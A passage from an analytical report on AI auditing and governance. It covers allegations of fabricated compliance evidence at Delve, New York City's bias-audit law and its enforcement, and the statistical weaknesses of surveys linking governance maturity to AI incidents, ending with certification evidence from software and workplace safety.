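A second inspector can check an auditor's work by measuring a factory's pollution again, but would find it harder to check whether a software company held a board meeting. The start-up Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security credentials, which many AI vendors send to their customers. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve of supplying evidence of events that never happened.

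DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes the experience of the writer's own company, a Delve customer, and draws on leaked reports and the accounts of other customers. The main allegations are:

- Delve's platform contained ready-made minutes of board meetings, a standard list of ten risks and three simulated security incidents, all of which a customer could adopt with a few clicks.
- Customers could publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work. The page for the writer's company included data-recovery exercises that never took place.
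- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms signed them.

According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, with the same typing error.

Delve denies the allegations. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could easily explain the shared structure and stock phrases. They would be a weaker explanation if reports on very different companies contained the same findings, and they would not explain invented board minutes.

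Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, has since cut ties with it, according to WeMoral and Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral also reports that a class action followed. Neither development proves the allegations, because an investor may leave to protect its own reputation and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit still have to prove their claims. Delve's customer list is also in dispute. Inc. names the AI company Lovable among clients that announced a move to a competitor, while Infinity Compliance reports Lovable's statement that it is not a Delve customer. Both could be accurate if Lovable had already left.

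According to the account, the writer's company knew that Delve's ready-made policies described safeguards the company did not have, but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. During negotiations, Delve cut the price of a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a security test. As in Gujarat, a buyer should ask how much checking the fee could have paid for, although a low price is not evidence of fraud, since good software can make compliance cheaper. If the account is accurate, neither Delve nor its customer had much reason to want a stricter audit. The customer's own clients needed one, but they had no part in the negotiation.

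### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

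The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and racial groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing its ratio, however low it is.

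In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from only 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore rank applicants with the same software, and only one would need an audit. The other might say that its managers give the interview equal weight. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and outsiders can't see how managers actually decide.

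When an audit is missing, the employer may be breaking the law, but it may also have no tool that needs auditing, consider its tool exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where researchers can't find it. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Because of it, researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

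Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help the plaintiffs. This could explain why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. An employer with a worse result could decide that its tool was exempt, or keep the audit to itself.

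Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software includes some automation or AI, though not all of it would fall under the law.

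The published audits have weaknesses of their own, one of which is that many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women, and 400 of them leave the question about sex blank:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who answered | 150 of 300 | 135 of 300 | 0.90 |
| Applicants who left it blank | 110 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.55 |
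| All applicants | 260 of 500 | 195 of 500 | 0.75 |

The auditor can calculate only the first row and would report a ratio of 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data of this kind could often hide a true ratio below 0.8.

An honest auditor gets little guidance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data. Because auditors have so much discretion, an employer can look for one whose methods are likely to produce a favourable result.

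### Who checks the checkers?

The city could have corrected some of these problems through enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer.

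The comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, including some that raised doubts about auditors' independence. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations in the review. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software caused the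 rejection.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more funding and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. For Local Law 144, the important change would be for the department to look for employers that use screening tools and publish nothing.

### Which remedies does the Gujarat result support?

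The Gujarat experiment supports using independent assignment, payment from a pool and back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues explain why one of these changes might fail without the others. If the fee rose but nobody checked the work, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If someone checked the work but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip work if the fee did not cover a proper audit.

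The experiment gives much less support to accreditation alone. Gujarat's auditors already held certificates from the regulator, and their reports were still badly wrong. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, and it gives buyers something to check. For example, according to Inc.'s summary of the allegations, Delve used unaccredited firms overseas. But accredited auditors still have an incentive to please clients who might rehire them the next year.

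Professional standards are most useful where honest auditors do not know what to do. Under Local Law 144, a common rule for missing data would stop two careful auditors from reaching very different conclusions about the same tool. But in Gujarat, auditors already had standard methods and report forms, and many ignored them. The allegations against Delve also concern a field with detailed rules on independence. If the allegations are true, the firms broke existing rules, and more rules would not have stopped them.

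The UK government has concentrated on building the market. DSIT's 2025 roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the UK AI assurance industry and sets out plans to remove the barriers they face. It estimates that the whole industry could add more than £18.8 billion a year to the economy by 2035 if the country also overcomes the obstacles to adopting AI. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so these plans now depend on its successor. A larger market would help buyers who can't find a qualified auditor, but it wouldn't necessarily make auditors more honest. Auditors in Gujarat competed so hard on price that the usual fee no longer covered the cost of the work.

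An "auditor of auditors" could do the back-checks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created one in the United States, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and imposes fines. But the companies still hire their own auditors. New York's experience suggests that such a body should repeat some of the audit work itself, because the department read the bias audits and missed most of the potential violations.

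Some AI audits would be fairly easy to repeat. A second laboratory could run the same scans through the same version of the X-ray tool, as long as the vendor kept that version available. An overseer could plant its own errors in the bank's queue of loan refusals and compare the detection rate with the one in the auditor's report. An audit of a management system is harder to repeat, because two competent people may disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate. A back-checker could still confirm facts, such as whether the software updates the auditor sampled had approval. Auditors should probably earn accuracy bonuses only for factual findings like these. If their pay depended on matters of judgement, they would have a reason to guess what the back-checker thinks.

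Payment from a pool would be simple to organise for a product like the X-ray tool. Vendors could pay a fee to a regulator or an insurers' association, which would then assign the auditor. Random assignment is less practical for frontier developers, because few organisations can do the work and each needs time to learn how the company operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Anthropic and OpenAI now invite their own evaluators. A regulator could instead choose evaluators from a list of qualified organisations and let the developer object only for specific reasons, such as an evaluator's ties to a competitor.

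The effect of liability depends on who bears it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences. This gives those companies a reason to read the reports, but it puts no direct pressure on the auditor. Making auditors liable would put pressure on them directly, but it would deter them only if false reports were likely to be discovered. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification for a false report, but the threat achieved little while nobody repeated their measurements.

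Liability can give an audited company a reason to publish nothing, as with New York's employers. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a legal protection for employers that publish their audits. Such protection would probably lead more employers to publish, but it should require them to correct any discrimination they find. Otherwise, an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 every year, keep using the tool and be safer from lawsuits than before.

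## Do organisations with better AI governance have fewer or milder AI failures?

Even a strict and honest audit of the X-ray vendor's governance would help patients only if good governance leads to fewer missed tumours, or to less harm when the tool fails. Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys in which executives describe both their company's governance and its failures. In some of these surveys, executives at better-governed companies report cheaper or milder incidents, but each result has other plausible explanations. No published study appears to have compared well-governed and badly governed organisations using independently recorded failures.

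### Maturity rose and incidents stayed level

For its *State of AI trust in 2026*, McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. It rated them on a four-level scale in five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, while the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at roughly 8%.

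The survey is too small to show that better governance made no difference. Eight per cent of 500 organisations is only about 40. If the true share had fallen by a quarter, from 8% to 6%, the change could easily have failed to show up in two surveys of this size.

The two years are also hard to compare. The previous survey, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and used four dimensions instead of five. Part of the rise in maturity may therefore come from the change in sample or model. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, another McKinsey survey, also found that the share of organisations scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year. If companies ran more AI systems but no more companies had incidents, incidents per system may have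 fallen.

None of the 2026 survey's ten headline findings compares the incident rates of organisations with high and low maturity scores. The survey did find that organisations that had given someone clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 for maturity, while those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. But this compares one aspect of governance with a score for governance, and appointing an owner may raise that score.

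The earlier survey came a little closer to answering this question. Among companies that had already invested in responsible AI, 22% named fewer AI incidents as a benefit. However, these companies all had to guess how many incidents they would have had without the investment.

### Twenty-five leaders

Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) makes a much stronger claim. In March and April 2025, the IT-services company surveyed 1,502 executives at businesses with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It scored each business against standards Infosys had set for trust, risk mitigation, data and AI governance, and sustainability. According to the summary, "leaders" that met the standards in all four areas can expect 39% lower financial losses and incidents that are 18% less severe.

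Only 25 companies were leaders. "Followers" met about three-quarters of the standards, and "beginners" met a few.

| | Leaders | Followers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies | 2% | 15% | 83% |
| Cost of incidents per AI initiative | $10,700 | $17,600 | $17,600 |
| Average severity of damage, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

If good governance reduces losses, followers should have lost somewhat less than beginners, but their costs were identical. Perhaps only the last few standards reduce losses. But there are so few leaders that a handful of lucky companies could also have produced the result. The cost figures cover only 1,029 of the 1,502 companies, so they may include fewer than 20 leaders.

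For severity, the 18% is roughly the difference between leaders and beginners. Leaders and followers differ by less than 3%. Judging by how widely the ratings varied across all companies, an average for 25 of them has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way, so the leaders' advantage over beginners is only just distinguishable from chance, and their advantage over followers is not distinguishable at all. The 0.7-point difference between followers and beginners is stronger evidence, because there were about 225 followers and chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

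How Infosys measures losses also affects whether governance appears to reduce them. A company that loses $1 million on 57 initiatives loses about $17,500 per initiative, while one that loses the same amount on 94 initiatives loses about $10,600 on each. Dividing by the number of initiatives is reasonable, because a company that uses more AI has more chances to fail, but the report does not do so consistently. Its finding that companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams uses total losses. Those companies ran 115 initiatives on average, compared with 93 for companies with medium-sized teams and 75 for those with small ones, so their losses per initiative were probably lower.

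The severity ratings may reflect executives' alarm as much as the damage itself. 39% of the executives who rated the damage chose one of the top two grades, which Infosys describes as threatening the company's existence. Yet the average company lost about $800,000 over two years, a tiny amount for a business with revenue above $1 billion.

### Two more surveys

The accounting and consulting firm EY published two surveys on responsible AI in 2025, both of executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The first, in June, found that senior executives' confidence in their AI systems exceeded the controls they had in place. The second (EY, 2025) covered 975 executives in 21 countries. Those whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. These are business results, which a company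 can improve while its AI treats customers badly.

EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with a defined set of responsible-AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks than companies without one. Written principles are unlikely to prevent so many problems by themselves, and are more probably a sign that a company is well organised in other ways.

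EY also found that companies that had lost more than $10 million because of AI risks reported having 4.5 out of ten correct controls on average, while those that had lost $1 million or less reported 6.4. Company size is a poor explanation for this difference, because larger companies would usually have more controls as well as larger losses. But the same executive reported both the controls and the losses, so someone with a low opinion of the company might have understated its controls and overstated its losses. Many of these executives also knew little about controls. When EY asked them to match suitable controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right.

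*Responsible AI Management*, by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, describes the fourth survey, a 2023 Ohio State University study funded by the technology company Cisco. An association of privacy professionals emailed the questionnaire to 35,000 people in the United States, and other groups also distributed it. The researchers received 75 usable responses. They found a correlation of 0.50 between the maturity of a company's programme and the value the respondent thought it created.

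That is a fairly strong correlation, but it concerns opinions about value, and the researchers did not count incidents. Respondents thought the programmes improved product quality more by increasing accuracy and meeting customers' expectations than by reducing defects. Judging by the published percentages, only 48 people rated the overall value. All of them reported at least a little value, including a handful who had described their company's programme as nonexistent or not yet implemented. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that companies with well-developed programmes may have been more willing to answer.

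Three of the four organisations behind these surveys, McKinsey, Infosys and EY, sell services that help companies govern AI, and the Infosys report recommends the company's own products. This may influence which results get attention, though it does not make the answers false. Infosys put the leaders' lower losses in its executive summary and left the higher losses of companies with large teams for later in the report.

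### Why one survey finds 8% and another 95%

| Survey | Share of respondents | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 8% | AI-related incidents |
| Infosys, 2025 | 95% | At least one of eight kinds of problem in the past two years |
| EY, 2025 | 99% | Financial losses from AI-related risks |

These figures can't measure the same thing. Infosys gave its respondents a list that included inaccurate predictions, which nearly every AI system makes at some point, and a lack of explainability, which many people would call a property of a system rather than an incident. In EY's survey, the most common problems included harm to the company's sustainability goals. EY also puts the average loss at $4.4 million, more than five times the Infosys figure, although both surveys covered companies with revenue above $1 billion.

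Experts do not agree on what counts as an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event only if it leads to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses and alleged harms. There is also no agreed rule for counting repeated failures. If an X-ray tool misses the same kind of tumour in 40 patients at 12 hospitals, that could be one incident, 12 or 40.

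Public records contain far fewer cases than the surveys imply. *Governing at Machine Speed*, a 2026 paper on enforcing AI policies, cites Stanford's count of 362 documented AI incidents worldwide in 2025. More than 1,400 of the executives in the Infosys survey said their own company had experienced at least one kind of incident in two years. The gap probably exists both because the public rarely hears about AI failures and because executives count many events that nobody would think worth reporting.

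### How a safer company can report more failures

A company can report only the failures it notices, and good governance should help it notice more. Suppose a careful company has 10 AI failures in a year and detects 80% of them, while a careless one has 20 and detects 30%. The careful company would report eight failures and the careless one six, so the careless company would look better in a survey.

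The bias can work in the opposite direction when a survey asks about severity. Suppose one in five failures at each company is serious (6 out of 7 for severity) and the rest are minor (2 out of 7). Serious failures are hard to overlook, so both companies notice all of them. The careful company also finds most of its minor failures, but the careless one misses nearly all of them.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
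|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 2 | 4 |
| Minor failures | 8 | 16 |
| Serious failures detected | 2 | 4 |
| Minor failures detected | 6 | 2 |
| Total reported | 8 | 6 |
| Average severity of all failures | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Average severity of reported failures | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The careful company's reported failures look much milder on average, although the true averages are equal. The Infosys results resemble this pattern. Companies with higher scores generally reported five or more types of incident, while those with lower scores reported three or fewer. Yet the higher scorers rated the damage as less severe. Among them, only the very best companies reported fewer types. Better detection could therefore explain some or all of the difference in severity between followers and beginners.

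Even companies with good technical monitoring miss failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Aviation and other high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, but no such system is widely used for AI. A company that starts recording near misses will see its incident count jump in the first year, and this may discourage it from recording them if customers or investors compare the totals.

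### What else could explain the link?

Failures can lead to better governance, so cause and effect may be reversed. A bank whose loan model wrongly refuses hundreds of people may then appoint a responsible-AI officer and set up a review committee. In a survey later that year, it would report both strong governance and a serious recent failure. Cases like this would make governance look less effective than it is. Infosys suggests that they are common, and that companies develop their governance by living through incidents.

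Company size can have the same effect. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those from smaller ones. For scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, the figures were 40% for larger organisations and 22% for smaller ones. If a large bank has five incidents a year across 100 AI systems and a small lender has one across ten, the bank has five times as many incidents but half as many per system. What each system does also matters, since a fault in software that approves loans is usually worse than one in software that sorts invoices.

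A selection effect makes governance look more effective than it is, because better companies choose to adopt more of it. A company with capable managers, enough money and skilled engineers is likely to have good policies, and it would probably build reliable AI even without them. In its 2026 survey, McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had higher maturity and were much more likely to report large profits from AI. Organisations that can spend that much presumably have many other advantages.

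Researchers can adjust for company size and industry if they have the data, but adjusting for the quality of a company's engineers is much harder. Nobody knows how large any of these biases is, so the surveys can't show whether the true effect of governance is larger or smaller than the reported differences.

### Records of real failures

For IBM's yearly study of data breaches, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had actually been breached. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026), 68% of them had no AI governance policy. IBM (2025) reported 63% in the previous year's study. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) calls the 68% the study's most consequential finding and treats it as evidence of governance failure.

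Every organisation in the IBM sample had suffered a breach, so the 68% with no policy can't be compared with the share among organisations without a breach. Having a policy might make a difference if that share were only 40%, but there would be no visible difference if it were also 68%. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* breaks the 68% down into 35% with no policy at all and 33% still developing one. Some of the second group may have started writing a policy because of the breach. The article also points out that IBM sells security products that the findings favour.

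In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that outsiders had collected in the AI Incident Database. They ran an automated search of the reports and other data on each incident for signs that the organisation had done what the EU AI Act, EU data-protection law and a voluntary US framework expect once a system is in use.

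Organisations had detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found the remaining 456. Under the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release, 87.5% of the incidents detected internally counted as compliant or partially compliant, compared with 5.3% of those found by outsiders.

The difference is very large, but the scoring method produces part of it. The researchers judged whether an organisation had complied with the monitoring duty by looking at how the incident was detected and whether the reports contained words related to monitoring. If a hospital's own monitoring team found a fault, for example, the case already met much of the standard for compliance. The researchers' statistical test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out the scoring as the cause.

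The percentages are also based on some small counts, 21 of the 24 internally detected cases and 24 of the 456 others, so reclassifying one case in the first group would change its rate by about four percentage points. The gap under the US framework was narrower, at 95.8% against 58.1%. That measure is less circular because it also covers actions such as withdrawing the system or informing the public, but it still includes evidence of monitoring.

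Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 cases are few, that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general, and that incidents an organisation finds and fixes quietly may never reach the database. They do not discuss the overlap between the detection method and the compliance score in their list of limitations. The AI Act's monitoring duty also did not yet apply to these incidents, so "compliant" means that a public report described something resembling what the law would later require.

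The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that this study, like the IBM study, contains only failures. If a company's monitoring prevented a fault, or caught one before it harmed anyone, the database probably has no record of it. The study compares how organisations behaved around a failure, not how often they failed or how much damage they did.

### Why simulations do not count as evidence

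*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) reports that simulated organisations at the top two levels of a five-level maturity model had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at the bottom. The simulation was run 750 times, covering five business scenarios at each of the five levels. The differences were statistically significant, but in a simulation that mainly shows that there were enough runs to see the effects of its assumptions clearly.

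Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, publish a model simple enough to show how this works. It concerns employees who use personal AI accounts at work. The model estimates how much of the protection in existing risk frameworks a company can't enforce in that situation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × share of controls in use)

The model includes seven types of technical control, such as software that stops confidential files from leaving the company. The gap is 0.77 with none in use and 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.08, with all seven. It shrinks by 90% because Bello and Hastings put 0.90 into the formula. If they had chosen 0.50, it would have shrunk by half. They say that the model is "not empirical" and that the direction of its results is "structurally guaranteed".

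Such a model can still help a company think about which controls cover which risks. But a buyer who reads that mature companies have 96% fewer incidents needs to know whether that figure comes from counting real incidents.

### A study that could settle the matter

Each existing study lacks something needed to answer this question. IBM's study covers real breaches but includes no organisations that weren't breached. Mumtaz and colleagues use incidents that outsiders recorded, but they infer governance from reports of the same incidents. Telukunta and colleagues studied both failures and maturity in AI agents, but could not connect them because all 35 deployments they scored fell in the lowest band.

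A better study would need organisations that adopt the same governance measures at different times. Suppose 120 hospitals use the X-ray tool, and a health ministry wants each of them to test every update on its own scans before installing it and to review missed tumours each month. The ministry can't train all the hospitals at once, so it picks 40 at random to start first. The others continue as before and join in later years.

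Someone other than the hospitals should count the failures. A national cancer registry could identify patients diagnosed with cancer within a year of a scan that the hospital had read as clear. An independent panel would then review the old scan, without knowing whether the hospital had started the programme, and decide whether the tumour was visible. That way, a hospital could not improve its result by looking less carefully for errors. Studies of workplace safety certification have used injury records in a similar way.

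The results for the first year might look like this:

| Missed cancers per 10,000 scans | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that started | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Hospitals still waiting | 14 | 13 | −1 |

The best estimate is that the programme prevented two missed cancers per 10,000 scans. The rate fell by three at the hospitals that started the programme, but it also fell by one at the waiting hospitals, perhaps because the vendor released a better version of the tool. Comparing only the two groups' final figures would put the effect at four.

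*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applies this method, called staggered difference-in-differences, to software developers who began using AI at different times. The study measures how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. It compares changes in output rather than total output because users and non-users already differed before the tools arrived.

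The calculation can still give a wrong answer. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) tests it on 5,000 simulated software teams, whose true results with and without AI are known. A simple before-and-after comparison overstated by 9% AI's effect on the share of software changes that caused failures, because defects were increasing anyway. A standard statistical model, two-way fixed effects, understated it by 8%, because the effect grew over time and teams adopted AI at different dates. A simulation is useful evidence here because it checks a method against a known answer. Researchers studying the hospitals should choose a version of the method designed for effects that build up gradually.

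The study would also have to be large. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 430,000 scans in each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed cancers from 12 to 10 per 10,000 scans. It would need more in practice, because scans from the same hospital tend to have similar errors. The ministry could get earlier results by planting scans with known tumours in the hospitals' queues, as the bank's auditor did with loan files. The planted scans would show only whether staff catch errors, not whether fewer patients come to harm.

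If a hospital in the programme finds a fault and the vendor corrects it for everyone, patients at the waiting hospitals benefit too, and the study will underestimate the programme's effect. Strict rules might also lead a hospital to use the tool less, so the researchers should report both the rate per scan and the total number of missed cancers, including those in scans the tool never read.

The EU AI Act will not automatically provide such a test. Its rules for the most sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit, all start on the same day, so no comparable group will still be exempt. The rules for regulated products, such as X-ray tools, start later, but comparing those tools with recruitment software would reveal little. The Act will also require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, according to Sidhu and colleagues. If companies start reporting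 at about the same time as they improve their governance, reported incidents will probably rise even if actual incidents fall. To find out whether the law works, authorities would need to start measuring failures before it applies, using sources such as cancer registries, court records and customer complaints.

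## What does certification in other fields show about the link to outcomes?

AI governance certificates are too new for long-term studies of the organisations that hold them. Other fields have certified organisations for decades, and researchers have compared those certificates with records of injuries, deaths, software faults and junk email. Some of the results are encouraging, while others reflect badly on certification.

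### Selection, causal effect and decoupling

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether makers of X-ray tools that hold a governance certificate miss fewer tumours than makers that don't. There are three basic ways in which the certificate and the misses could be related:

- **Selection.** Safer companies are more likely to apply, and the certificate changes nothing.
- **Causal effect.** Companies improve because they have to meet the standard.
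- **Decoupling.** Companies write the policies that the standard requires, but staff carry on as before.

In their simplest forms, these would produce the following numbers of missed tumours per 10,000 scans:

| | Certified makers, before | Certified makers, after | Uncertified makers, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Causal effect | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Decoupling | 10 | 10 | 10 |

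A researcher who has only the figures from after certification can't tell selection from a causal effect, because certified makers miss eight tumours and uncertified makers ten in both cases. Both explanations can also be true at once. Selection can work in the opposite direction too, which economists call adverse selection, if the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to get a certificate.

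A certificate can help a hospital choose between two vendors even if certification improved neither of them, as long as better companies are more likely to hold it. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs certification itself to make vendors better, because buyers can't use the certificate to identify better vendors once every vendor has to hold it.

### Why policy and practice drift apart

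The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt similar departments, job titles and procedures, even where these do little for the work, because societies share beliefs about what a properly run organisation looks like. They called these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted, whether or not they are true. An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, which helps it attract support and avoid blame.

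However, the expected structure may get in the way of the work or conflict with other expectations. Organisations deal with this by keeping the structure for outsiders to see and letting staff work as they think best. Close inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, so everyone involved tends to keep inspections light and assume good faith, which lets the gap persist without anyone having to lie. For example, an X-ray vendor might set up an AI ethics committee because customers expect one, and the committee might meet every quarter while the engineers release an update every month.

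In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion" in Britain, in which auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not examine everything these organisations did, so they increasingly examined the organisations' own systems of control. Power argued that such audits can become rituals that reassure people without revealing much about the work. He thought they can fail through decoupling, where a few specialists satisfy the auditors and shield everyone else, or through colonisation, where the audit affects daily work but people start to serve the audit instead of the work's purpose. For example, radiologists might spend so long documenting their checks that they have less time for the scans.

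Power's description fits ISO/IEC 42001 uncomfortably well, because its auditors examine the system by which a company controls itself.

A structure adopted for show can still change what people do. A company that appoints a safety manager to impress customers now has someone with a budget and a professional interest in finding hazards. Some evidence suggests that this is the more common outcome. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, in which those with a certified safety management system scored higher on both systematic procedures and specific preventive activities. It therefore concludes that window dressing is not a general feature of certified workplaces.

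A small group of certified workplaces in the survey had many procedures but few preventive activities, which looks like decoupling. Another small group made considerably less effort than uncertified workplaces. However, the workplaces reported their own efforts, and the survey did not measure whether fewer people got hurt.

### Software: maturity and quality

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, used data on 30 software products from one large IT company to test the Capability Maturity Model's premise that good process yields good products. Products developed at higher maturity levels had higher quality. The extra procedures took more effort, but better quality meant fewer defects to fix and less rework. They found that, on balance, higher maturity reduced both the total effort and the time to complete a product.

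All the products came from the same company, so the result can't be explained just by better companies choosing to become mature. But if the company's maturity rose over the years, its tools and its staff's experience probably improved too, which could explain some of the gain. A result from one company also may not apply to others.

Agrawal and Chari looked at 37 projects from four organisations, all at level 5, the highest. Most factors that earlier research had linked to effort, quality and development time had less influence in these projects. This fits the model's prediction that results vary less as organisations mature. However, the comparison is indirect because the sample had no lower-level projects.

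This is the most favourable evidence for AI maturity models, which copied the structure of the software model, but it does not automatically apply to AI. A software defect is usually a failure to do what the specification requires, but no specification lists the correct reading of every possible X-ray. In a related study of products that one company developed over 12 years, Harter and Slaughter list ambiguous requirements as a factor that reduces quality, and the requirements for an AI system are often more ambiguous than those for ordinary software.

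### Workplace safety: the same standard in three countries

OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for health and safety at work, closely parallels ISO/IEC 42001 because both prescribe processes rather than results. Unlike AI failures, work injuries appear in official statistics.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found a clear selection effect, in that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer cases of injury and illness than comparable ones. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), each additional case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years.

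To separate this from a causal effect, the researchers matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases serious enough for the worker to need a different job or restricted duties by 24%. On this evidence, the certificate is useful both to buyers who want to identify safer suppliers and to companies that want to become safer.

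Bureau Veritas, which sells such certificates, wrote that the study "eliminates all doubt" about their value. Two European studies suggest otherwise.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. Three years after certification, the risk of a severe accident was 15% lower at the certified workplaces. Most of that difference existed before certification, since the risk was already 14% lower two years beforehand. Reportable accidents overall did not fall either.

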